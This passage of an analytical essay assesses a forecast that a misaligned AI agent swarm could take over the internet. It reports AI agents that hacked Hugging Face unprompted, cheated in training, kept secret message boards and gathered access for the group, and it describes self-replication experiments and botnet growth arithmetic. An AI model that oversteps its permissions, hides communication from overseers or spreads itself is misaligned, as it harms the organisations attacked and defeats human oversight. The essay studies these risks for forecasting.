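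Martin's complaint therefore does little to weaken METR's findings about how the agents behaved, which came from reading transcripts. It matters more for Amodei's forecast. A security specialist could have judged whether a better-defended company would have kept the agents out, a question METR did not try to answer. OpenAI consulted CrowdStrike, a security firm, but published the conclusions itself.

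### From one company to the whole internet

Agents have attacked a company as a group without anyone asking them to, and AI is improving faster than before. Amodei therefore argues that a more capable swarm with "a similar level of misalignment", meaning a similar tendency to pursue goals its developers did not intend, could do catastrophic damage.

The attack is well documented, and the behaviour is not limited to OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July and found a fourth in August among transcripts that its first search had missed. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already recorded dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. Most were presumably less serious.

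There is also good evidence that the relevant abilities are growing. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a British government test, gave five models 201 tasks that a model might need to do to copy itself and survive. None could complete the whole process. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports later tests by Palisade Research, in which the success rate for self-copying rose from 6% to 81% in a year. Euronews (2026) points out that Palisade had planted security flaws in the target computers, so the 81% is weak evidence of how models would do on real networks, but the rise is still large. Amodei bases his claim that progress sped up in the summer on OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of how much AI now helps to build its successors.

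It is an assumption that misbehaviour will continue at a similar level. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised messages between agents had become more common during training, which suggests that developers could train these behaviours out, or accidentally make them worse. OpenAI has since tightened its test environments, restricted internet access and spent more on monitoring. However, earlier fixes are not encouraging. OpenAI wiped the message board when it rebuilt the affected server in July, but agents had started a new one by 8 July.

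Amodei also leaves out a step between the agents' break-in and a takeover of the internet. The agents broke into one company to pass a test, and a lasting botnet would not have helped them do that. Some evidence does point toward a botnet, since Greenblatt lists getting shared infrastructure and login details among the agents' reasons for joining in, and OpenAI describes agents that dropped their own tasks to gather access for the group. But they took over dozens of servers, and the essay doesn't explain how a swarm would get from there to the entire internet.

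### The missing mechanism

Martin called Amodei's forecast "not a credible warning." Johnson reports that Martin objected in his newsletter that it did not explain how the agents would break in, how the botnet would last or how it would escape law enforcement, and that it assumed nobody was monitoring.

A month later, Anthropic offered part of an explanation in a post that Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) described as apparently the first attempt to explain how such a botnet might form. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, argued that small models "may be months away" from copying themselves across cheap devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. Nobody could switch off such a network from one central point, and a model, unlike ordinary malware, could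 work out how to use a device it had not encountered before.

The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, copied itself to all eight machines of a test network in four of five attempts. But the machines could be entered without a login, so Zhou and Freeman treated the result as an upper limit on real-world success. The model directing the copying also ran on a separate server, because the simulated devices were too small for it. Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

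Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, objected that the experiments involved no self-replication and no hacking. He is right about the hacking, since access was already open. He is partly right about replication, because the model's files did spread but a computer outside the network was in control. Martin called the post an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more worried, since a worm that can improvise and needs no central service might be hard to contain.

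Martin's point about monitoring is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests and two of them did not notice until Anthropic contacted them, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. But a botnet of millions of devices would be much easier to notice than one quiet intruder, and by then police and internet providers would be looking for it too.

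### Computing power

An ordinary botnet costs its owner almost nothing to run, because the program on each hijacked device is tiny. Rob T. Lee told Sabin that an AI swarm needs models and computers to run them on. If it uses a commercial model, the provider can monitor it and cut it off. If it uses an open one, somebody has to pay for the computing. "Either way it's a clear leash we've never had on a botnet," Lee said. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, who agrees with Matt Tait that the most capable models can't run outside data centres.

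Zhou and Freeman tried to get round this by splitting a model with 26 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned) across 15 TV boxes. The model ran at 0.39 tokens a second, so writing a 10,000-token plan would take about seven hours.

Such a botnet would grow slowly at first. Zhou and Freeman think it might take days to double. If it started with 15 devices and doubled every three days, it would reach 600,000 in about 46 days without interference. That is roughly the peak size of Mirai, a 2016 botnet of cameras and other household devices. Mirai infected more than 65,000 devices in its first day. To stop the AI botnet from growing, defenders would have to clean or block about a fifth of the infected devices every day. They would have weeks to organise, but owners of TV boxes seldom install updates.

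The larger problem for the forecast is that it needs a model that is both strong and small enough to run on TV boxes, and none exists yet. A model that small is much weaker than the one that attacked Hugging Face, and a model as strong as that one needs a data centre, where someone can turn it off.

The best reply to Lee is that the swarm does not have to run on the devices it hijacks. It could stay in a data centre and write ordinary malware that spreads for it, as human criminals do. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technologies, suggested to Ortutay that agents could arrange to run on an outside cloud service whose owners did not know what they were hosting. The control Lee describes works only if the company that has it is paying attention, and OpenAI took nine days to notice agents that it was running itself. So Lee's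 objection is strong against a botnet that lasts for months, but weaker against one that does a lot of damage in its first week.

### What "the entire internet" could mean

Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, told Sabin that taking over the whole internet is expensive and nearly impossible because the internet consists of so many different networks and technologies. She thought it more useful to ask what "take over" means in practice.

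Evidence from real botnets supports her view. In March 2026 the American, German and Canadian authorities acted against four botnets that had together infected more than three million devices. Those devices were enough to launch hundreds of thousands of attacks on websites, and most people never noticed.

Nobody seems to have defended the literal claim strongly. A better defence of Amodei is that a swarm could do terrible damage without controlling most of the internet. Rahul Madduluri, a co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that persistent swarms "can actually cause many billions in damage today", because they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers. Jack Nelson, the security chief of the software company Ivanti, thought that thousands of agents making merely adequate decisions very quickly could cause meaningful disruption. Ortutay recalls that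 in 2024 one faulty update from a security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, with no attacker involved.

Madduluri and Nelson work for companies that benefit from fear of attacks, but the 2024 failure makes their view plausible. A hospital that loses its main software supplier is in trouble even if the rest of the internet still works. Their argument supports a warning of billions of dollars in damage, perhaps at any time, but not the word "entire" or Amodei's figure of hundreds of billions.

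### A test with the safeguards off

Sabin also noted that OpenAI had turned off the model's safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, for the hacking test. Martin repeated a Turing Award winner's joke comparing the incident to a plane crash after someone had removed the anti-crash system and told the autopilot to fly into the ground. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the security was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on severe risks, called it negligence.

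Even if all this is true, it is only moderately reassuring. AI companies have to test a model's dangerous abilities with some safeguards off, so these conditions are ordinary inside a laboratory, where the models are usually the most capable in existence. OpenAI's agents had also started leaving each other messages in May, during training, weeks before the hacking test that led to the attack. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without a company's filters, and OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to have comparable abilities soon.

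The objection does show that better isolation and quicker monitoring would probably have prevented the attack. If companies have learned from the incident, that is a reason to doubt the assumption that a "similar level of misalignment" would go unopposed in 2027. Amodei fears they won't learn fast enough.

### A version that someone could score

Asked about the scenario, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said that nobody yet knows how likely it is: "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed". Almost any outcome would fit that answer, as it would fit Amodei's sentence. A forecast that people could check might read:

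We estimate a 3% chance that, before 12 September 2027, AI agents acting without human direction will control at least one million devices for 30 days in a row. We have low confidence in this figure because, although agents have attacked outside companies, no one has seen them build a botnet. We would count the event only if investigators from two organisations recovered the agents' instructions or logs and found no human operator.

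The last condition is necessary because criminals have built networks of far more than a million hijacked devices without AI, as they did with the Conficker worm, so a network of that size would prove nothing by itself. The 3% is a judgment, and the table shows how a sceptic and a worried forecaster might reach different figures. All the figures are guesses, and the figure for each step assumes that the steps above it have happened.

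| Step | Sceptic | Worried forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Agents again attack outsiders without instructions | 80% | 80% |
| They begin to hijack devices in bulk | 15% | 60% |
| The network reaches a million devices | 20% | 60% |
| It lasts 30 days | 50% | 80% |
| All four | about 1% | about 23% |

The two agree only about the documented part. The sceptic's figures seem to fit the evidence better, since the agents at Hugging Face did not attempt the second step and the TV-box experiments needed help with the third. The estimate here is therefore 3%, which is nearer the sceptic's total.

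Amodei's claim was about capability, so it needs a separate test. An independent evaluator could build a network of 1,000 devices of many kinds, most patched, with defenders on duty. The forecast would be whether a swarm could keep control of half of them for a week. Amodei would have to supply the probability, since only he knows how worried he is.

Some evidence will arrive well before September 2027. It would count in favour of the forecast if:

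- small models match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026;
- somebody finds a program outside a laboratory that carries its own AI model and spreads by itself;
- agents keep their hold on outside machines after their developer has shut them down.

The forecast would be less likely to be right if small models fell behind schedule, or if outside evaluators with good access to the companies found that such incidents had become rarer and that developers now stopped them within hours.

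A quiet year would be only weak evidence against the worried forecaster. For someone who thinks the two columns equally likely to be right, the chance that the worried forecaster was right would fall from 50% to about 44% if no such botnet appeared, and rise to about 96% if one did.

A quiet year might also mean that the warning worked, since Amodei published it to persuade companies to slow down. He still wanted that two months later, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that Anthropic had begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get much the same access as employees, and proposed laws that would include limits on how fast AI improves itself. Its summary of the September essay repeated the three-step plan for slowing down, which starts with those evaluators, but left out the botnet and the 6 to 12 months.

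In the same essay he objected to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what people do. That is a fair objection to a single figure like 3%, but he could still give two estimates, one if the leading companies slow down and another if they carry on as they did in the summer of 2026. The difference between them would show how much he expects his plan to reduce the risk.

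## Whether alarms wear out their audience

If September 2027 passes and no swarm of AI agents has taken over the internet, some people will take the next warning from an AI company less seriously. People who favor waiting for evidence see this loss of trust as a main drawback of warning early, and it is the K in the cost-loss rule. Psychologists call it the false alarm effect, or the cry-wolf effect. Most of the research on it concerns tornado warnings, and the results conflict.

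### Electric shocks and tornadoes

Breznitz (1984), in *Cry Wolf*, studied the effect in a laboratory by threatening people with an electric shock. After he had called off one shock, people reacted to the next threat with less fear. In some experiments, they could protect themselves at any time during three successive warnings, which lasted three minutes in all. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. His experiments show that the effect exists when the same person repeats the same threat to the same listener within a short time, but warnings outside a laboratory are seldom that simple.

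American tornado warnings are a harder test, because about three in four are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation between areas), tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, other things being equal. They did not observe whether people ignored warnings, but inferred it from the casualties.

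For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 people within about a month of a tornado or a tornado warning in their county. They compared what people said they had done with the county's false alarm ratio over three years. Each extra percentage point in the ratio was associated with about 2% lower odds of taking any protective action. If 60% of people acted in one county, about 55% would act in a similar county whose ratio was ten points higher.

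This result is weaker than it looks because the 804 people lived in only 17 counties, which gave at most 17 false alarm ratios to compare. The analysis also left out the strength of each storm, which may have differed between counties and affected how people behaved.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect in four online surveys of about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States. The actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether that person reported taking action. The surveys were large enough that they would very probably have detected an effect as strong as the one Trainor and colleagues estimated. After a false alarm, people reported more relief and gratitude than anger. While 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, 44% said they would be more critical of future warnings.

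### Actual and perceived false alarms

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study measured.

| Study | Measure of false alarms | Outcome | Result where false alarms were more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Actual ratio | Deaths and injuries | More of both |
| Trainor and colleagues | Actual ratio | Reported action, weeks later | Less action |
| Trainor and colleagues | Perceived frequency | Reported action, weeks later | No difference |
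| Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events* | Perceived errors | Trust, and response to an imagined warning | Less trust, less response |
| Lim and colleagues | Actual ratio | Reported action | No difference |
| Lim and colleagues | Perceived frequency | Reported action | Slightly more action |

People are bad at estimating how often warnings are wrong. Lim and colleagues' participants estimated on average that 39% of warnings were false alarms, while the actual figure in their counties averaged about 87%. In both studies that compared perceived and actual false alarm ratios, people in counties with more false alarms did not notice them more. Lim and colleagues found slightly more action among people who perceived a high ratio, perhaps because people who follow the weather closely both notice more false alarms and shelter more often. People who already distrust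 forecasters may remember more of their mistakes, which would explain Ripberger and colleagues' result.

The actual ratio avoids this problem because residents can't influence it, but it is odd that it would affect behaviour if nobody notices it. People may learn from experience without being able to put a number on it, or the counties may differ in some other way. The cry-wolf effect is probably real for tornadoes, but it seems modest and may be absent in some places.

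Ripberger and colleagues also asked about events that came without a warning, and found that these reduced trust too. So an agency that stays silent to protect its credibility can lose it anyway. Hospitals that installed SolarWinds updates in 2020, for example, had reason to wonder why nobody had warned them.

### Fewer alarms or stated probabilities

If false alarms make the public stop listening, people who issue warnings could issue fewer or state the odds. LeClerc (2014) compared these options in an experiment in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, which he later published with Susan Joslyn as *The Cry wolf effect and weather-related decision making*.

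The 354 students in the analysis played the manager of a company that salts roads. On each of 60 nights they could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the roads froze. By the cost-loss rule, they should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computer advised most of them when to salt. LeClerc set it to recommend salting to some groups once the chance of freezing reached 10%, and to others only at 20%, 30% or 40%. The share of false alarms fell from 68% at the 10% threshold to 53% at the 40% threshold. Half of the advised students also saw the chance of freezing each night.

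When the computer used the correct threshold of 20%, the students' decisions cost an expected $1,050 a night if they saw only its advice and $991 if they also saw the probability. Perfect decisions would have cost $920, so showing the probability removed almost half of the avoidable cost. Raising the threshold to 30% without showing probabilities reduced the cost only to $1,033, a difference that could easily be chance. But this cut false alarms only from 64% to 60%, so it was a weak test of what a large reduction would do.

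The students' trust was a poor guide to the quality of the advice. They tended to trust the computer more when it raised fewer false alarms, even though following its advice would have left them with nothing at the 40% threshold and $15,000 at the 20% threshold. A security agency that judged itself by surveys of public trust might therefore warn too rarely.

### Warnings people stop seeing

People can also stop noticing true warnings just because they see them repeatedly, an effect called habituation. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while showing them security warnings and found that activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared. Warnings whose appearance changed held attention better.

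People still heed some familiar warnings. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users. Users ignored fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious software or phishing. Chrome users clicked past about 70% of the warnings about faulty encryption certificates, which often appear because a harmless website is badly set up. Firefox users, who saw a different design, clicked past only about a third. A warning's design and reliability seem to matter, as well as how many warnings people have seen.

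*Security Fatigue* (Stanton, Theofanos and colleagues, 2016), a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a broader weariness. It drew on interviews with 40 people about their online habits. More than half expressed fatigue, although the interviewers had not set out to ask about it. Some felt that they could do nothing to protect themselves, or that security was somebody else's job. The sample was small, and these people were tired of passwords and constant decisions, not newspaper headlines. In a hospital, the nearest equivalent is a technician who receives dozens of urgent patch notices a week and might not read the next one marked "critical", even if every earlier one had been accurate.

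### Fear and a usable remedy

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis of 248 samples with more than 27,000 people in total, found that frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour on average. They worked better when they told people about something effective they could do. An earlier meta-analysis by Witte and Allen (2000) found that messages causing strong fear without offering an effective response produced the most defensive reactions, such as denying the danger.

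Van Bavel, Rodríguez-Priego and colleagues (2019) tested online security messages on 2,024 internet users in five European countries, who made a purchase in a simulated online shop. One message described what could go wrong, and another explained how to reduce the risk. Both made people behave more securely, but the advice worked significantly better. Adding the threat to the advice gave no further benefit.

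This supports the defenders who prefer a patch notice to the bare claim that "AI could hack hospitals". The August 2026 open letter falls between the two, since it asked organisations to patch their systems but did not say which flaws mattered most. Amodei's warning of an AI botnet offered a remedy only for AI companies and governments, so it could worry the owner of a TV box but gave them little to act on.

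Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about human extinction from AI have not led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They also argue that concern rises more when the message is about nearer harms, such as lost jobs. Warnings about a hospital closed by ransomware, which is also a nearer harm, may avoid some of these problems.

### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harm

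Some critics of AI warnings worry that people have a limited supply of concern. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Some participants saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was and how much it would matter.

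The catastrophe headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which participants considered more likely than a catastrophe. The best evidence that the headlines distracted people from present harms came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. In the third experiment, which had more participants, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact 0.11 points higher.

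This is fairly strong evidence that a few alarming headlines don't immediately make people care less about present harms. But Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions right after one reading, while Chatham House complained that talk of cyber-doom distracts from ransomware and basic security. A hospital board can worry equally about ransomware and rogue AI and still have to divide one budget between them. To test for that kind of distraction, researchers would have to measure the money and staff time spent on each problem.

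### How large the credibility cost is

The tornado results can be used to roughly estimate K for the invented group of hospitals. A warning of a real attack saves them £100 million if they all act on it. Suppose an agency sends them 20 warnings a year, of which 15 are false, and 60% of the hospitals act on each. Ten more false alarms would raise the false alarm ratio from 75% to 83%, and Trainor and colleagues' estimate implies that the share acting would fall to about 56%. Warnings of the five real attacks could save £500 million in total, so the four-point drop would reduce the savings by about £20 million, or £2 million for each extra false alarm.

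The effect on sheltering was larger, with odds about 5% lower for each percentage point, which would make K about £5 million. Lim and colleagues' results suggest that K is near zero.

| Source of the estimate | K per false alarm | Warn when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | About zero | 2% |
| Trainor and colleagues, any action | £2 million | 3.9% |
| Trainor and colleagues, sheltering | £5 million | 6.7% |

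The £3 million assumed earlier is therefore reasonable, if tornadoes are a fair guide. Under all of these estimates, someone who thinks an attack has a 10% chance should warn the public, but a 1% chance would not justify a warning.

Patch alerts are fairly similar to tornado warnings in that they are frequent, usually come from an official source and include instructions. General warnings about AI differ in ways that could make K smaller or larger. Many have no date, so people may grow tired of them, as *'Deaf Ears'* (Mackie, 2016) describes with repeated warnings of floods and bushfires that have not yet come.

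General warnings also come from many sources, so if a company's forecast fails, people may trust the NCSC less too, even though it never endorsed the forecast. The warner's motives matter as well. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning that did not come true, while 35% described one that nobody should have issued, and some of these spoke of lies. Many people suspect AI companies of using warnings to sell their products, but few suspect the weather service of a similar motive. A failed warning from an AI company therefore probably reduces trust more than a failed tornado warning, though none of these studies tested that. Explaining why an alarm was false may help, as the guidance in *False alarms and near misses* (2023) recommends.

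It is also unclear whether a false alarm about a catastrophe does more harm than one about a local attack. The earlier answer to very large values of L relied on the assumption that it does, but the tornado studies count every false alarm equally.

People who give warnings also risk blame for false alarms, which can distort their decisions. In ten studies with 5,342 participants, *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) found that people were reluctant to warn of unlikely but very large risks because they feared blame if nothing happened. An official who could lose a job over a false alarm may stay silent even when the public would benefit from the warning. Companies that profit from alarm have the opposite incentive, so the public could hear too few warnings from officials and too many from companies.

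### An experiment with real alerts

A national agency such as the NCSC could measure K for security alerts directly. It would randomly assign volunteer organisations to four groups for a year. Two groups would receive every alert the agency judges to have at least a 10% chance of leading to attacks on similar organisations, and the other two would receive only those with at least a 40% chance. Within each pair, one group would also see the probability. The agency would not invent any alarms, and it would send emergency alerts to everyone.

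At the end of the year all four groups would receive the same serious alert, and the agency would check from outside how many had installed the patch within a week. This avoids the main weakness of the tornado surveys, which relied on self-reported behaviour. To reliably detect a fall in the patching rate from 60% to 55%, the agency would need about 1,530 organisations at each threshold, or 3,060 in total. It should also ask the organisations how often they think its alerts are wrong, to learn whether perceived false alarms matter separately from actual ones.

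General warnings about AI need a different trial, because the public reads them in the news and can't install anything to stop a botnet. Researchers could recruit a few thousand people and show some of them forecasts from AI companies and others forecasts from government agencies, all of them real and with dates. Once the dates had passed, they would tell everyone which forecasts had come true. They would then send the participants a genuine notice about a security update for their phones and count how many installed it. If people who had seen companies' forecasts fail were slower to install an update recommended by the government, false alarms from one source would be weakening the response to warnings from another.

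## What happens to a hedge in the news and in readers' minds

If Dario Amodei's forecast fails, people will blame him for the version they remember. For many, that will be a headline or a friend's summary of one, which may be stronger than anything he wrote. The credibility a forecaster loses after a false alarm therefore depends partly on whether journalists report the hedges and readers remember them.

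### One sentence and four headlines

Amodei limited his claim in several ways. He called the takeover "my worry", which expresses concern without giving a probability. He wrote that the swarm "could be capable of" it, which is a claim about ability, and he gave a range of 6 to 12 months. The forecast also applies only if somebody builds agents more capable than those that attacked Hugging Face but similarly misaligned, because "such a swarm" refers to the agents he imagined in his previous sentence.

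The sentence also contains an "if" that is easy to misread. Amodei wrote that the damage would keep growing "if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary guardrails". This condition applies to what happens after the takeover, so it does not make the takeover any less likely.

Headlines from four news outlets show how editors handled these limits. The technology site VentureBeat covered the essay the day it came out, in Franzen's (2026) *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, and the full headline added "in 6-12 months". Tom's Hardware published *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* the next day, and its full headline also quoted part of Amodei's sentence. TechSpot published *Anthropic CEO warns AI botnet swarms could soon take over the internet* (2026) on 14 September. SecurityWeek ran the Associated Press story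 *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Give Safety Measures* (2026), whose headline did not mention a takeover.

| Limit in Amodei's sentence | Franzen | Tom's Hardware, own words | Tom's Hardware, quotation | TechSpot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "my worry" | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| "such a swarm" (stronger, similarly misaligned) | Lost | Lost | Words kept, meaning lost | Lost |
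| "could" | Kept | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| "capable of" | Lost | Lost | Kept | Lost |
| "6–12 months" | Kept | Lost | Kept | "Soon" |

News coverage kept "could" more than the other hedges, but "could" is the least informative to readers. The coverage dropped "worry" everywhere, replacing it with "says" or "warns". The Tom's Hardware headline quotes Amodei from just after "it's my worry that" and capitalizes the next word, as if his sentence began there. VentureBeat put "take over the entire Internet" in quotation marks, but Amodei had written "capable of taking over", which describes an ability rather than an event.

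Lack of space doesn't explain these losses. The VentureBeat headline has 19 words, and a 16-word alternative could include all the limits in the table, if only roughly: "Stronger AI swarm may be able to hijack the internet within a year, Anthropic chief fears."

People who opened the articles got more information. Franzen and Tom's Hardware both printed the whole sentence, and TechSpot called the botnet "theoretical" and reported the "if" correctly. But Franzen's opening paragraph overstated the speed by saying the swarm might seize control "within half a year", the short end of the range. It also understated the scale by writing "computers across the internet" where Amodei had said the "entire internet".

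The editors also chose which part of the essay to lead with. In the lines Franzen quotes from Amodei's announcement on X, Amodei describes an essay about slowing the industry down, with a three-part plan, and doesn't mention a botnet. The Associated Press headline is closer to that emphasis. Still, Amodei must have known which sentence reporters would pick out of a long essay about evaluators and coordination.

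News reports can change numbers too. Tom's Hardware quoted the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who put the chance that AI would kill all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". The site introduced this as a 10% chance by the end of the decade, which cuts ten years to about four. Readers can catch this mistake by comparing the two sentences, but it is much harder to prove that "soon" misrepresents 6 to 12 months.

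People who warn the public can make a hedge harder to drop by building it into the claim. An editor can cut "It's my worry that" and still have a complete sentence, but removing the figure from "there is a 3% chance that AI agents will control a million devices" would require rewriting the claim. People giving warnings may fear that editors would ignore a story hedged this way, and there is some evidence from medical news on whether they would.

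### Exaggeration at the source

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases about health research from 20 leading British universities with the scientific papers behind them and the news stories that followed. It looked for three kinds of exaggeration.

| Exaggeration | Share of press releases with it | Share of news stories with it, if the release had it | Share of news stories with it, if the release did not |
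|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers stronger than in the paper | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Correlation presented as cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal results applied to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Most of these exaggerations were already in the press release, and exaggerated releases did not clearly get more coverage. But Sumner and colleagues only observed what happened, so press officers and journalists may have exaggerated the same exciting findings independently.

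Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial, *Claims of causality in health news*, on 312 press releases from nine press offices. For each release, the researchers suggested a headline and main claim that matched the strength of the evidence, a caveat that the study could not establish cause, both, or neither. They then examined 2,257 news stories.

The effects were small when the releases were compared by assigned group. Caveats appeared in 15% of stories about releases meant to have one and 10% of stories about the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Many press officers in every group had become more cautious, which blurred the comparison. The differences were much larger when the releases were compared by what they finally contained. Caveats appeared in 20% of stories when the release had one and in almost none when it did not. News headlines matched the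 evidence 60% of the time when the release did and 32% when it did not. This second comparison isn't randomised, because the press officers decided which releases ended up cautious.

Neither comparison showed that caution reduced coverage. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to publish a probability, although editors may not be equally interested in cautious claims about diet and about the end of the internet.

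The trial also shows that a caveat is likely to reach few readers. Suppose a company states a limit clearly in its announcement, 20% of news stories repeat it in the text, and 40% of readers get past the headline. Only about 8 in 100 readers would see the limit. The 40% is invented, but any plausible figure gives a small result, so a company that wants readers to know about a limit should put it in the announcement's title.

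AI companies can do this because they write their own titles. Google itself announced that "the era of autonomous attacks" had arrived, so reporters didn't have to exaggerate. The title of the MIT paper on ransomware also contained its mistake, the claim that AI "drives" 80% of attacks. The medical research fits forecasts like Amodei's less well. His essay was cautious by comparison, and editors removed the caution.

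### The supermarket freezers

On the weekend of 10 and 11 October 2026, attackers remotely switched refrigeration units in hundreds of French supermarkets to defrost, spoiling food. Alexander Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets*, passed on a French broadcaster's report that the attackers had targeted older software in controllers made by the Danish company Danfoss. Two days later the finance minister said about 700 out of 10,000 stores had been affected.

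By then the Associated Press had a fairly complete ordinary explanation. Charlton and Durbin (2026) reported in *Cyberattacks hit European supermarket chains and disrupt refrigeration systems* that most of the affected Danfoss systems were old products that no longer received updates. Copeland, another maker, also traced its problem to a discontinued generation of controllers. In August the security firm Claroty had published flaws in both companies' products and found "numerous controllers" that anyone could reach from the public internet. Christopher Whyte of Virginia Commonwealth University thought the supermarkets had "almost certainly" left the controls open to their wider networks. He said such an attack was not very difficult, and that similar attacks on water and power systems had been fairly common for years.

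Charlton and Durbin then wrote that AI's role was "unclear", and quoted Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, who said AI had contributed to a rise in security incidents. He also raised the possibility that an AI laboratory's experiment had caused the attack, as when OpenAI breached an Australian health department's website in September. The story includes no evidence from the French case to support his comments.

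Nine days later, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, wrote that the freezer attacks "may have been facilitated by agents". Lawson checked the Wikipedia page Marcus linked as support and found no mention of AI agents. Lawson also quotes a Politico report in which experts thought the hackers had most likely used traditional methods against devices needlessly exposed to the internet.

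Lawson uses the two pieces to illustrate tactics he had already documented in warnings of cyber-doom. One is *conflation*, as in Marcus's list, which lumps together bank customers' AI agents, suspected use of Chinese models in attacks on Japan, deepfakes and even AI's effects on education. *Strategic ambiguity* uses vague wording that lets each reader supply the meaning. The harm itself can be vague, as with Marcus's word "mayhem", or the harm can be definite and its cause vague, as with spoiled food that agents "may" have had something to do with. *Appropriation* uses the fear caused by one event to warn about a different danger. At its worst, it blames the event on that danger without evidence, which Lawson calls turning fact into fiction. *Determinism* presents a possible future as settled, and Lawson's example is Chandrasekaran's remark that people should "absolutely expect" more such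 attacks.

The criticism of Marcus is strong. He offered the freezers as one of several signs that his earlier prediction of a "perfect storm" in cybersecurity had come true, so he was using an unsupported guess as evidence. Lawson's case against the Associated Press story, which he calls a "textbook case of appropriation", is weaker. He quotes only the paragraphs about AI and leaves out that the story had already given Whyte's "almost certainly". He also writes as if the manipulation were intentional, but a reporter on a deadline, interviewing a talkative professor, could produce the same paragraphs by accident. As for determinism, a forecast of more attacks may well be correct.

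### How a true "may" misleads

"The attack may have involved AI" was true in October 2026, since nobody had ruled it out. Readers have to guess what probability "may" implies, as they do with "could", and they reasonably assume that a reporter has some reason for mentioning AI.

Suppose a reader thinks that AI plays a large part in 10% of big cyberattacks. The reader also assumes that reporters raise AI in 80% of stories about those attacks and in 20% of stories about the rest. After seeing AI mentioned, the reader should put the chance at

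(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.08 / 0.26, or about 31%.

If reporters in fact raise AI in 80% of *all* such stories, because everyone is asking about it, the mention is uninformative and the chance is still 10%. The reader tripled the estimate by assuming reporters are more selective than they are. Each mention becomes less informative as journalists ask about AI more often, but readers may take years to notice.

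Reporters can reasonably defend raising the possibility of AI. After Hugging Face and the Australian breach, an AI laboratory's mistake was no longer a ridiculous explanation. Whyte himself found it unusual that the attackers had apparently demanded no ransom and stolen no information, which would fit an aimless AI agent as well as a vandal or a hostile state. Readers were already wondering about AI, and if reporters had ignored the question, they would have left it to people on social media. Charlton and Durbin said plainly that they did not know and put the ordinary explanation first.

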